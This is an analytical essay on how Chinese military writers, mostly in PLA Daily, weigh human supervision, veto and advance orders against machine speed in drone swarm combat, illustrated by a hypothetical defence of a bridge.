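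People might also have to leave because machines are better at the job, even when people have time to think. Chinese authors often list machines' advantages. Li Minghai credited machines with speed, precision and freedom from fatigue, and people with creativity, flexibility and initiative. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng wrote in *PLA Daily* that unmanned systems can work in extreme heat and cold, under high pressure, without oxygen and amid radiation. Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming expected future systems to tell friend from foe and strike precisely on their own.

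These claims are about different abilities. Surviving radiation is a reason to use drones, but remotely piloted ones would be enough. Precision and freedom from fatigue are good reasons to let software aim. Only the claim about telling friend from foe concerns the decision to attack, and it was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

In the same article, Zhou and Gao argued for joint operations by people and machines. Gao shares a name with one of the three writers who had called for machine command eight months earlier. If he is the same man, he evidently saw no conflict between giving machines the fast tactical decisions and keeping people in the operation.

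AlphaGo's victory seemed to show that machines could surpass human judgment. Kania reports that influential PLA strategists took it as proof that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions. One *PLA Daily* commentary compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak for a swarm fight because Go players take turns and both see the whole board, whereas the defenders at the bridge may not know how many attackers there are or which carry warheads.

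The PLA may have reasons of its own to find machines attractive. Kania notes that it lacks recent combat experience, has struggled to recruit skilled personnel and tends not to trust junior officers to make decisions. But she also warns that automated systems often need more highly trained people to run them, and that leaders who will not delegate to officers may not want to delegate to software either. Li Renbo and Huang Jin were among the early Chinese sceptics. In September 2017, they warned against treating AI as all-powerful and wanted the military to choose its uses according to actual needs.

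Showing that people must leave the engagement because machines are better would require trials in which a swarm acting alone does better than the same swarm under a human supervisor. The Chinese papers discussed here offer lists of machines' strengths and the example of a board game. This evidence is enough to justify giving software some of the work, but not to show that a person makes the results worse.

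### Machines shooting at machines

A defending swarm may raise fewer moral objections than other autonomous weapons because its targets have nobody on board. Navies already accept automatic guns on many warships for last-second defence against missiles. Once the crew switches such a gun on, it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further approval. The argument is that a swarm should be allowed to fire at drones on the same terms.

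The speed argument explains why a force would want to remove people from the engagement, but not why doing so would be acceptable. It is easier to accept when machines destroy only machines, because this largely removes the usual worry about software deciding to kill someone and leaves the risk of a mistake.

In Iida's summary, Yuan, Gao and Zhang give the slowness of human reactions as their reason, though their examples would also suit a moral argument that autonomy is acceptable against unmanned targets. In missile and network defence, the defender mostly acts against missiles and computer code, and the same is true of air defence when the attackers are drones. Chen, in Kania's paraphrase, also relies on speed, and Ma gives no moral ground for autonomy in his broadcast remarks. Pei and Shi use "unmanned against unmanned" to describe who will do the fighting, without saying what that permits.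 But this is a handful of texts, some of them in English summary, so other Chinese authors may well argue from unmanned targets. Kania observes that air defence and shipborne missile defence are already highly automated, but this is her own comment about modern militaries.

The analogy with the ship's gun is imperfect because the gun stays on the ship and fires at nearby objects coming towards it, while a defending swarm can travel, chase targets and meet aircraft uninvolved in the attack. At the bridge, a rescue helicopter might cross the area, or wreckage might fall on the nearby town. The safety of permitting a swarm to attack unmanned targets depends on how well its software can recognise them.

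The argument also does not cover swarms that attack people. China Brief reported that the PLA was interested in using swarms to overwhelm the defences of fighter aircraft and aircraft carriers. In such a battle, only the carrier's defenders could say that they were shooting solely at machines. The argument therefore supports automation on only one side, and in the case that most interested Chinese planners, that side would be their opponent's.

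Drones that can ram other drones could presumably also attack a missile launcher and its crew. When CETC revealed a swarm of 67 drones in 2016, an animation in media reports showed a swarm hunting down a launcher and diving on it. A commander who relied on the argument would therefore have to limit which targets the swarm could attack, as well as launching it only for defence.

Mixed forces make it harder to take people out of the engagement. Ma wants crewed and uncrewed units to fight together, and other Chinese writers expect people and machines to become partners in combat. If a piloted aircraft flies among the attacking drones, a defending swarm allowed to hit everything in the area may kill the pilot. The commander could sensibly require human approval for any target large enough to carry a person, but that would bring a person back into part of the fight.

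### An opponent who still has people

The speed argument assumes that the enemy has already given its decisions to machines, which may be false. The argument is weaker if the attackers at the bridge also wait for a human operator, because both sides then have the same handicap and the defender can keep up without removing anyone.

When Chen wrote in 2016, the American military, against which the PLA measured itself, had not officially removed people from the engagement. Kania describes it as relatively cautious about autonomous weapons at the time, especially in decisions to use force. Chen's singularity was therefore a forecast of where competition might lead.

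American writers have made similar forecasts. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, also uses "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI on the battlefield. He had written the preface to Kania's report, so the two uses of the term are probably connected. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, suggests that very advanced AI may sideline human decision-makers. A Chinese reader could take such forecasts as signs that Americans are about to remove people from the engagement, just as an American reader could take Chen's article as a sign of Chinese plans. Each side could then automate for fear that the other will, before seeing the other do so.

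Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, said of the competitive pressure in 2017, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" But he also thought the highest form of future intelligence would combine people and machines. Kania warns that the pressure to decide faster than an enemy could drive escalation, as each side's automated moves prompt the other's.

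A supporter of the speed argument could reply that waiting for proof is dangerous, because a force might not learn that its enemy has automated until it loses the first fight. That risk is a good reason to build the capability and keep it in reserve, but it does not show that a commander must use it against an opponent who still relies on human approval.

Another version of the argument requires no assumption about the enemy's operators. Ships defend automatically against anti-ship missiles, even though these weapons make few decisions, because the missiles arrive so soon after the ships detect them. A swarm on a fixed course could create the same problem even if a person had planned every turn. The time available to respond depends on distance and speed, which engineers can measure, whereas a defender will rarely know whether a person on the other side is still approving the shots. Jamming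 is a separate reason for autonomy, because it can cut off the operator however much time remains.

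## The case for a human supervisor who can intervene

Chen and Stewart found that nearly all the Chinese concepts of operation they reviewed for unmanned forces put people "on the loop", where they watch the machines and can intervene. These concepts require human intervention for kinetic strikes, which physically destroy a target instead of jamming or deceiving it.

The condition about strikes puts the supervisor back in the loop at the moment of firing. At the bridge, the defending swarm could search, track and jam under supervision but would need a human decision before it rammed anything, though one decision might cover the whole raid. These are outlines of how a force would fight, so they show what their authors prefer, not what the software in a real swarm permits.

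A newer source supports the same conclusion. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for key phrases. The number that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision in AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the assertion has spread little faster than coverage of the subject, but growing enthusiasm for AI has not displaced it. Lim reasons that a claim the newspaper's editors have approved so often reflects the institution's position, whatever individual officers privately think.

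That position covers very different swarm fights. A commander who approves every interception keeps the final decision, but in a sense so does one who launches the swarm and then watches. The position would even fit Chen Hanghui's forecast that commanders will lose individual combat decisions but keep ultimate authority. The articles that discuss autonomy are more specific, according to Lim. In them, commanders delegate autonomy within bounds and keep the authority to intervene.

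When Iida surveyed PLA writers in 2020, the view that people should have the final say at high levels of command was entrenched. The writers still disagreed about how to divide the work between people and machines, and they had no settled term for it. The terms they used included "joint decision making" (人机共同决策) and "mixed decisions" (人机混合决定). Iida also cites the Japanese scholar Asano Ryo, who saw a split between keen theorists and more cautious practitioners.

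### How command by intervention works

Under command by intervention, the supervisor directs the fight mainly by interrupting it. The bridge shows what this would require in practice.

Once the commander has set the swarm's limits and launched it, the supervisor needs a display that summarizes the whole fight, since nobody can watch thirty video feeds at once. It might show both groups, the edge of the permitted area, the number of interceptors left and any contact the software cannot classify. It should also show how old the information is, because a display delayed by several seconds shows where the drones used to be.

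Something then has to prompt the supervisor to act. The software might raise an alarm when a pursuit nears the town or a contact doesn't resemble the other attackers. Dong Jianmin's proposed software, which would prompt commanders to decide, could work this way. Alternatively, the supervisor might receive information the swarm cannot get, such as news that a rescue helicopter has just taken off. An alarm depends on the software recognising a situation it may handle badly, and such news helps only if the supervisor has attention to spare.

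The supervisor could recall the whole swarm, forbid attacks on one target, shrink the permitted area, or ban ramming while still allowing jamming. Recalling the whole swarm is quick but may mean losing the bridge. A narrower order weakens the defence less but takes longer to choose.

If the supervisor does nothing, the swarm follows a default set beforehand. It might continue attacking, or it might follow the attackers without striking until it has permission. Chen and Stewart's finding suggests a mixed default, where the machines continue most activities on their own but wait for permission before a physical strike.

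The default matters most when jamming has cut the link, because the swarm then receives no orders whether the supervisor is satisfied or is trying to intervene. If the swarm waits, the enemy can disable the defence by jamming it. If it continues, it may go on attacking after the supervisor has lost the power to stop it. The commander has to choose between these risks before launch, and may reasonably choose differently in a crisis than in a war.

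### Doubts about the machines

One reason to keep a supervisor is that the software may fail, a risk Chinese specialists have written about at length. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI and related technologies. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of them and people in the defence industry wrote another 16, so many of the doubts come from inside the system that would build and use the weapons.

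Several authors described AI as "weak", meaning that it suits specific tasks with clear requirements and boundaries. They warned that a neural network trained on too little data performs poorly in new situations, and that an enemy can mislead it with adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. An attacker could change the look or movement of its drones so that the defenders' software takes them for birds. Some also wrote that AI could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. This matters even in a fight between drones, because a helicopter with non-combatants aboard could cross the area.

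Chinese military writers also worried about a shortage of suitable training data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even a real battle might not provide good training data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what happened. A defending swarm trained on Chinese exercises could become much better at stopping Chinese attacks than attacks by other militaries.

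Bresnick presents these problems as barriers to fielding military AI, so we have to infer that the problems support having a human supervisor. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a commander could also respond to unreliable software by testing it longer, using it only in simple cases or requiring approval for every shot. Supervision is the best response only if the software usually works and a person can recognise the cases where it doesn't.

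The articles also predate much of the recent progress in AI, so their complaints that it cannot handle abstract concepts or reason for itself are probably outdated. Concern about data, however, has grown. Lim found nine *PLA Daily* articles linking AI to data quality, training data or similar subjects in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warned that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets, and that narrow training sets produce systems with "high score, low ability".

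Other surveys of the newspaper found similar worries. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed over 370 of its articles and reported that the PLA acknowledges the risks of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. Iida cites cautionary articles from 2019 by Yan Xiaofeng, by Zeng Zilin and Zou Li, and by Wang Chunfu. He takes from them the concern that algorithms built for predetermined conditions may respond poorly to surprises or to false information planted by an enemy. Planted information could also mislead a human supervisor who has no other source to check it against.

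Lim adds a danger absent from the newspaper articles. Xi Jinping's purges give officers a reason to send false reports to their superiors, and those reports may corrupt the data that military AI depends on. This is a foreign scholar's inference, and Lim notes that it applies less to systems trained largely on sensor data. A swarm that tracks drones by radar would be fairly safe from inflated readiness reports, but it could still perform badly if its developers trained it on falsified exercise results.

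### What a person adds

Other Chinese authors argue from human strengths. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argued in *PLA Daily* in 2019 that machines cannot surpass human creativity, thought and flexibility, because technologies such as deep learning are products of human wisdom. According to Iida, Wang concluded that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", at the core of the OODA loop.

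Wang's reason is weak, since people often build machines that outperform them, as AlphaGo had shown. His point about flexibility is stronger. If the attackers at the bridge do something the designers of the defending swarm never imagined, a person may at least notice that the situation is strange and could then stop the swarm from applying a plan made for a different fight.

Li Minghai would leave calculation to machines and give people the high-level decisions that require a certain artistry. This division gives only limited support for a human supervisor in the engagement, because assigning thirty interceptors to forty moving targets is mostly calculation. Deciding to let some attackers through to save interceptors for a second raid might count as artistry, but a commander could do that without supervising each pairing of interceptor and target.

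Some writers expect the boundary between person and machine to fade. Xu Chunlei, Yang Wenzhe and Hu Jianwen described a future "command brain" (指挥大脑) that would work as an extension of the human brain, and expected joint decisions to become the norm. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expected people and machines to change from master and servant into partners. These articles, both in Iida's survey, make a case for keeping people involved but are vague about authority, because a supervisor must be able to overrule the swarm and "partner" does not establish whose decision prevails when the two disagree.

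A human supervisor might also contribute combat experience. Some writers Bresnick read doubted that data could ever give AI weapons such experience or a full understanding of future battles. But few serving Chinese officers have fought a war either. Lim points out that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, have been under investigation since January 2026. A swarm supervisor would need a different kind of experience, gained by watching many swarm fights and learning which signs of trouble matter. Realistic exercises could provide some of it, although they would share the weaknesses of the exercises used to train the software.

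### Responsibility and Party control

The justification Lim found most consistently in *PLA Daily* was responsibility. A 2025 article argued that AI cannot settle who holds command authority because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. If a defending swarm shoots down an airliner, a court can punish an officer but not an algorithm. Better software would not remove this reason, because even a swarm that chose its targets perfectly could not be held responsible for its choices.

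However, the PLA could assign responsibility without having a supervisor in the engagement. It could hold the officer who launched the swarm responsible for everything it did, much as an artillery commander is responsible for shells that nobody can call back. Supporters of a human supervisor must therefore also argue that it is unfair, or dangerous, to blame an officer for choices they had no chance to prevent.

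The PLA is the armed force of the Communist Party, which has long insisted on controlling it. Foreign analysts often expect the Party to keep people in command for this reason. The Party can appoint, watch and remove officers. If software decides when to fire, some of that control passes to the people who write and update it, and perhaps to an enemy who breaks into it. On this view, a human supervisor keeps the use of force within a chain of command that ends with the Party leadership.

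Chinese writers seldom make the argument from Party control in public. Lim found that *PLA Daily* articles on the subject used operational language well over twenty times as often as the language of Party control. The count covers wording, not motives, and Lim warns that professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the Chinese military. An officer who defends the commander's authority may be protecting the Party's control, or protecting the officer corps from interference by both algorithms and politicians. Still, Party control is mainly a motive that outsiders attribute to the PLA.

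The Party's interest could also favour machines. In a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Lim discusses, three American analysts drew on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests to argue that the leadership does not fully trust its chain of command. They suggested that it may use AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for such substitution in *PLA Daily* and concluded that any move towards it would contradict the military's stated position. The dispute is mainly about headquarters software, but if the leaders distrust their officers, they may also want to rely less on the judgment of a swarm's supervisor.

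### Escalation by mistake

A machine's error may do the most damage outside the fight where it happens. If the two sides at the bridge were in a crisis but not yet at war, the defending swarm might mistake a surveillance drone for an attacker, chase it across the border and destroy it. The other government could not tell whether this was a software error or an order, and might retaliate as though it were deliberate.

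Many writers in Bresnick's study worried about this kind of outcome. They warned that losing control of an AI system could increase the risk of escalation, that unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely, and that biased algorithms could produce misjudgments and false alarms. Some of these warnings concern nuclear command and early-warning systems, where a mistake would be far worse than the loss of a drone, so they apply to swarm fights only by analogy. The analogy is closest at the start of a crisis, when neither side is sure what the other intends.

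A supervisor could keep the swarm away from the border or call off the chase. The supervisor could also tell senior commanders what had gone wrong before they decided how to respond. Yuan, Gao and Zhang seem to have had something similar in mind when they reserved politically sensitive tactical actions for direct human command.

Other Chinese authors think AI could make war more likely even if it works perfectly. Iida cites Zhao Xiangang and Liu Xiaoxing, and separately Chou Hao and Liang Kui, for the concern that leaders may go to war more readily when unmanned weapons reduce their own side's casualties. CNA likewise found Chinese writers who expected cheap robotic systems to make war more likely by reducing casualties and expense. A supervisor can do nothing about that danger, because political leaders decide to go to war before any swarm takes off.

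### A veto in name only

The main objection to supervision is that a person who cannot follow the fight cannot use a veto effectively. If plans change faster than the supervisor can check them, an order to stop arrives after the swarm has moved on to other targets, and perhaps after it has hit the wrong one, even if the supervisor has a stop button.

American military writers recognise the problem too. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, traces how human judgment is compressed as machine autonomy rises and identifies the points where intervention becomes necessary. It recommends training operators in technical fluency and "cognitive discipline", including understanding how AI shapes what they perceive. Such training may teach supervisors to distrust a persuasive display, but it cannot give them much more time to intervene.

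The objection is strongest against a veto over individual interceptions. A supervisor who cannot judge which of forty attackers an interceptor should ram may still see that the whole fight is drifting towards the town. The supervisor can therefore still have a real power to stop the fight when stopping a single interception has become impossible. How useful that power is depends on how long the fight lasts and whether the swarm can stop safely.

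Even then, the supervisor may not intervene. Calling off the defence over a doubtful contact risks letting thirty or forty real attackers reach the bridge. If the software has been right many times before, most people will probably let it continue. Some writers Bresnick studied warned about this tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgment, called automation bias. They also doubted that people would trust recommendations that the software cannot explain. A supervisor might therefore stop a good defence because they distrust the software, or let a bad one continue because they are used to relying on it.

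The link between the supervisor and the swarm may also fail. Chinese specialists in the same study wrote that military links with high bandwidth and little delay are difficult to maintain, and that drones produce growing amounts of video for those links to carry. Others worried that commanders may not know when an enemy has entered their network. In that case, the supervisor could see false information or order a halt that never reaches the drones.

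A nominal veto also undermines the argument from responsibility, because the supervising officer would be blamed for the loss of an airliner without having had any practical chance to save it. The PLA would have someone to punish, but the veto would not have made the passengers any safer.

In the Chinese writing that Iida, Bresnick and Lim describe, no author directly explains how a supervisor could follow a machine-speed engagement, though some of the proposals might help. One writer in Bresnick's study expected research to focus on making AI explainable and trustworthy, but explanations are useful only if the supervisor has time to read them. Dong's prompts could direct the supervisor's attention to the right place, but the supervisor would then depend on the software to report its own mistakes. If it could be built, the "command brain" might remove the gap between human and machine understanding.

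Yuan, Gao and Zhang come closest to an answer, because their exceptions to machine command would return command to people only in certain fights. The exception for complex environments creates a new difficulty, because the jamming and deception that make a fight complex also make it harder for a person to command. The political exception is more practical, because a commander will usually know before launch that the bridge lies near a disputed border and can forbid the swarm to strike without approval.

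## The case for placing human judgment before the battle

A limit that the commander sets before launch still applies after jamming has cut the operator's link to the swarm. Some Chinese military writing points towards extending this approach to the whole fight. People would make all their decisions in advance, and the swarm would then follow them without further human input. People can't keep up with the fight, but they wouldn't need to, because they would have nothing to decide while it lasted.

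At the bridge, the commander would first choose an aim, such as keeping the bridge standing until a convoy has crossed. The commander would also set the area, the permitted targets and the rule for stopping, as for a field of loitering munitions. The commander probably did not write the algorithms that recognise targets and assign them to interceptors, but does decide to trust the algorithms with this job.

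This view lets an author say both that people decide wars and that machines decide engagements, because the first claim is about command of the operation and the second is about the engagement loop. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), a *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 favoured a similar model, in which humans plan and AI executes. The *PLA Daily* article was about command in general. It treated AI's "predefined algorithmic boundaries" as a weakness because they make its responses unoriginal, but those boundaries are the main attraction for anyone who wants to control a swarm in advance.

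Control through foresight is also an old theme in Chinese military thought. In June 2019, a *PLA Daily* article on "war design" quoted Mao Zedong's 1938 warning that without prediction, people become bound by war instead of controlling it. Mao was writing about foreseeing the course of a war, which is very different from programming a fight that lasts minutes.

### What Yang and Gao take from Sun Tzu

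Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong invoked Sun Tzu's *Art of War* in a *PLA Daily* article of 21 July 2021 on how to win unmanned and counter-unmanned operations. Their first heading includes the phrase 庙算制胜, roughly "winning by calculation in the temple", which alludes to Sun Tzu's description of leaders making an assessment in the ancestral temple before a battle. The line they quote, that whoever knows when to fight and when not to fight will win, comes from a different chapter.

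Yang and Gao want commanders to compare the two kinds of operation by purpose, forces, restrictions and cost. They write that an American Predator drone costs about $3 million and an F-22 fighter about $123 million. The defender often cannot tell where an unmanned attack will come from or its purpose, and may need a whole network of sensors and weapons to stop it. They also warn that counter-drone action can easily escalate a war. These considerations bear on whether and how to fight far more than on which drone to attack.

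They expect people's work in the combat loop to "greatly decrease" (大大减少) as the technology improves. But they think teams of crewed and uncrewed forces will remain the most effective for a long time, partly because crewed forces better understand a war's patterns and tempo. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a commander finishes making decisions before the battle starts.

The article comes closest to a standing permission when it proposes dense strikes on unmanned forces that enter a defended area. It also mentions that some countries have begun testing collisions between swarms. But it doesn't specify who would authorise the strikes, what the commander must settle beforehand or when the attack should stop. It leaves the commander the decision to fight and some feel for the tempo, so it supports the advance-decision view less than its heading suggests.

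On the same newspaper page, Hu Jianxin discussed "black swan" events, meaning surprises that nobody planned for. He wanted detailed plans and hard training, but thought that handling the event on the spot mattered most. He wrote that commanders should have plans without being bound by them. Writers can cite Sun Tzu for this position too. Two months earlier, in *PLA Daily* on 18 May 2021, Liu Yuanyuan had quoted Sun Tzu's remark that war has no constant form and urged commanders to keep correcting their decisions as the enemy changes.

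### Rules and algorithms as a form of command

A *PLA Daily* article of 20 April 2023 on teaming crewed and uncrewed platforms describes a more practical version of advance control. It proposes giving an uncrewed platform a starting state, an end state and constraints on what it does in between. The platform would then keep formation, avoid threats and carry out its orders "relatively autonomously" (相对自主地). Crewed platforms would still issue those orders, so people would stay close to the fight.

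Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin of PLA Unit 66133 had gone further in 2019. In *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考*, an article on swarm tactics, they wrote that a swarm can fight autonomously "according to pre-programmed requirements" (按照预先编程要求), choosing its own targets, dividing up the attack and matching weapons to tasks. They described what an attacking swarm could do to air defences and did not discuss what a commander should allow.

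Pre-programming a swarm is difficult because its behaviour emerges from exchanges among its drones. A commander could approve every rule the individual drones follow and still be surprised by what thirty of them do together. To know what the order will lead to, someone has to test the whole swarm repeatedly, preferably against an opponent trying to disrupt it.

How much the commander can settle beforehand also depends on how much freedom the weapon has. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, also writing in the 18 May 2021 issue, divided intelligent weapons into three types:

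| Type | What the weapon works from | A possible version at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (规则型) | Set rules | Attacks any drone that enters a fixed area |
| Adaptive (适应型) | The operational intent | Is told to keep the bridge open and works out where to fight |
| Deliberative (慎思型) | An operational concept | Gives up the bridge to save interceptors for a more important crossing |

The bridge examples are illustrations and do not come from the article. With a rule-based swarm, the commander's choices limit what can happen. With a deliberative swarm, the commander would set little beyond the purpose, although one could still say that people had decided everything in advance.

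Li, Zhang and Cao expected commanders in this kind of warfare to face incomplete information, uncertain boundaries and unclear rules of engagement. They warned that if much of the fighting takes place between unmanned systems, the risks will be impossible to estimate and hard to control. Unclear boundaries and rules would also make it harder for a commander to decide in advance.

An enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. In April 2021, an article in *PLA Daily* warned that once machines identified targets and planned strikes by themselves, deception with false data would target machines as well as people. The article recalled how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy by sending two reconnaissance aircraft to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy. At the bridge, attackers who had worked out the defenders' rule could send cheap decoys into the area until the interceptors ran out,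 or wait for the permission to expire.

Some Chinese writing places the human role earlier, with the people who prepare the data and software. An article in *PLA Daily* of 11 February 2020 contrasts informatized operations, which have the human in the loop, with intelligentized operations, which have "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). It recommends that people become assistants in work such as reconnaissance and pattern recognition. The engineers who choose the training examples would then help determine what the swarm treats as an attacker, perhaps years before the commander gives an order.

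Software might even take over part of the calculation before battle. The Washington Times (2019) quoted a Chinese military expert, identified as Mr. Li, who thought better algorithms would let a force predict how the battle would develop and find the best way to fight, so that it could achieve "prevailing before battle starts". If the commander merely signs the plan that the software recommends, humans will exercise less judgment before the battle as well as during it.

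Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping's article on strategic wargaming, also in the issue of 18 May 2021, gave people a larger role. They wanted AI to serve as an "external brain", while the decision-maker's strategic thinking supplied the "soul" of the exercise and people led the evaluation. They were writing about major strategic questions, but a commander could use the same method to test a swarm's orders and see where they go wrong.

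The best technical argument for this division of labour comes from Jia and Wang, the two civilian scholars. They wrote in 2020 that AI does well at tasks with clear limits, explicit rules and easily quantified values, and that many strategic questions cannot be reduced to such terms. People should therefore choose the aims, and machines could handle a fight that people have confined to a fixed space and time. But Jia and Wang also noted that autonomous swarm combat still required decisions from people in crewed units. Confining the fight also doesn't make it predictable, because the commander who sets the boundaries of the area may not know what will fly into it.

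### Victory through quantity

A *PLA Daily* article of 17 March 2026 argued that cheap drones could win by quantity. McCauley (2026) analysed the article in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, written for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. The PLA article relied on Lanchester's square law, a simple model of attrition in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers.

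Suppose the thirty defending drones and the forty attackers are equally effective and fight until one side has none left. In the model, their respective strengths are 30², or 900, and 40², or 1,600. The attackers win with about 26 drones left, the square root of the difference. To match the attackers, the defender would need ten more drones, or drones about 1.8 times as effective.

The law assumes that every drone can attack any opponent and survive to attack another. Interceptors that ram their targets violate this assumption, because each can destroy one attacker at most. Thirty of them would leave at least ten attackers flying. A larger force would still have an advantage, but that advantage would no longer grow with the square of its size.

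In a strategy that relies on large numbers of drones, people make many of the important decisions well before the fight. McCauley reports that the PLA authors say such a strategy depends on mass production, cost control and a steady supply of drones to units. They also expect numbers to make up for some human weaknesses, since drones do not suffer fatigue or stress. It would make little sense to produce cheap drones by the thousand and then have a person approve each interception, although the PLA authors do not draw this conclusion in McCauley's account.

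They leave strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments to people. A commander can do the first two before the battle but can respond to a sudden development only after it happens. They might mean surprises in the wider operation, such as a second raid on another bridge. If they mean surprises within the swarm fight, advance decisions are not enough, and a supervisor must be able to intervene. McCauley's summary fits either reading. He comments that reliance on human control could lessen the impact of autonomous systems. That loss would come mostly from responding to surprises, since decisions made before launch don't slow the fight.

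### A ten-minute permission

Suppose the commander at the bridge permits the defending swarm to attack any drone that enters a defined block of airspace during the next ten minutes. Intelligence has reported an incoming raid, and the airspace is supposed to be empty. In the fourth minute, a civilian drone carrying blood to a hospital strays into the block because jamming has disrupted its navigation. The swarm correctly identifies it as a drone and destroys it.

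The software has made no error, because the order covered any drone. Whether the commander judged this case is less clear.

| Question | Did the advance decision cover it? |
|---|---|
| Is the bridge worth defending by force? | Yes |
| Where and for how long may the swarm attack? | Yes, and the courier was inside both limits |
| Which objects may it attack? | Yes, any drone |
| Is this particular drone hostile? | No, the commander assumed that every drone in the box would be |
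| Is stopping it worth the loss of the blood? | No |
| Should the attack continue after the mistake? | No, the permission simply runs for six more minutes |

The commander may have considered the risk of a stray drone and accepted it. That would be a real judgment about the risk, but not about this courier. If the possibility never came up, no human made a judgment about it.

Advance decisions are most useful for controlling risks of this kind. Suppose one stray drone crosses the box every five hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters during a ten-minute permission is about 3 per cent. Cutting the permission to two minutes would reduce the chance to about 0.7 per cent, and a smaller box would lower it further. But if commanders issue the same ten-minute permission a hundred times during a campaign, the chance that at least one stray enters an active box rises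 to about 96 per cent. Whoever is responsible for all the commanders may therefore find the total risk unacceptable, even if each commander finds the risk of a single permission acceptable.

The commander could also write a better order. An exception for drones that transmit the right identification code would save a friendly scout that strays in, provided the code gets through the jamming. The hospital's courier drone would have no such code. An order to spare anything that doesn't fly like an attacker might save it, but the software would then have to judge how attackers fly. Each exception covers one more case the commander can foresee, either with a rule or by handing a judgment to the machine, but unforeseen cases remain uncovered.

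### Control, or a new name for its absence

Supporters of deciding in advance can point out that armies already do this when they lay minefields or fire artillery. Some American writers now doubt that human control belongs at the moment of firing. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that by the time the AI asks for approval of a specific strike, it is far too late to involve a person. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls the belief that higher stakes make a human in the loop more essential "in important respects, wrong".

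The limits in the bridge example also constrain the swarm. It can't chase a retreating drone over the town, and it has to stop after ten minutes even if its software would otherwise continue. A person chose those limits for reasons that might not be built into the software, so it would be unfair to call the commander's decision a formality.

Still, all of that judgment comes before the engagement loop begins. Once the swarm is fighting, nobody reconsiders whether an object is hostile or whether the attack is still worthwhile. An author who relies only on advance decisions has therefore accepted that people exercise no judgment during the engagement, even while insisting that they remain in command. That claim is honest if the order is narrow and the commander can reasonably predict how the swarm will carry it out, but people are in command in name only when the order is so broad, or the software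 so unpredictable, that the commander cannot say beforehand what they have permitted.

Humans could also lose control gradually, as permissions widen, without anyone clearly deciding to give it up. In May 2020, *PLA Daily* carried a warning that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, and that several AI systems operating together could make accidents more likely.

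One safeguard would be to issue short permissions that expire unless the commander renews them. If the courier's loss became known in minute five, the commander could let the permission lapse at minute ten or renew it with a smaller box. With ten-minute permissions, the commander would have three chances to reconsider after the first order in a forty-minute battle, but none in a battle that ended in ninety seconds.

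## Whether the fight is too fast for a human decision

The officers who argue about the human role rarely give figures for how long a swarm fight would last. Yuan, Gao and Zhang say people react too slowly for air defence, and Pei and Shi cite unnamed experts who expect the tempo of combat to multiply, but neither claim includes a timing.

Technical papers and news reports give some relevant numbers. Sun and colleagues' review of civil counter-drone technology gives typical drone speeds and detection ranges. *Trajectory prediction and interception algorithm for large maneuvering multi-rotor UAV* (Sun Minghui, Bian Jingyuan and colleagues, 2025) tests a single drone that follows an intruder with a camera and a laser scanner, predicts its path and intercepts it. CCTV's demonstration of the truck-launched Atlas swarm, which Global Times dates to 25 March 2026, included a launch interval. The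 most striking figure is in The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (January 2026), which describes a fight between two small swarms at Beihang University in Beijing.

| Figure | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones fly at about 2 to 50 metres per second (7 to 180 km/h) | Sun and colleagues | General figure in a review |
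| Radio monitoring can detect and locate drones within about 2 km | Sun and colleagues | Claim by the studies they reviewed |
| Microphones usually detect drones within a few hundred metres | Sun and colleagues | General figure in a review |
| One interceptor stops over 85 per cent of targets flying at 12 metres per second or more | Sun Minghui and colleagues | Experiment and simulation |
| The Atlas launcher releases drones three seconds apart | CCTV demonstration | Statement on state television |
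| Five defenders destroy five attackers in 5.3 seconds | The Wall Street Journal | Simulation |
| Software plans paths for a thousand drones within milliseconds | Duan, Mei and colleagues | Simulation |

The table doesn't give the time a person needs to approve a shot, although the argument that the fight is too fast for a human decision depends on it. The fastest times come from simulations, which can leave out the delays that sensors, radio messages and motors cause in real drones.

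Against fast attackers, the interceptor may reach its limits before the operator does. Many attackers would fly faster than the 12 metres per second (43 km/h) in the single-drone tests. Sun and colleagues say that ramming drones can so far hit only targets that manoeuvre little. They attribute this to the fast, precise sensors and guidance that high-speed interception requires, and quicker approval would not fix that problem.

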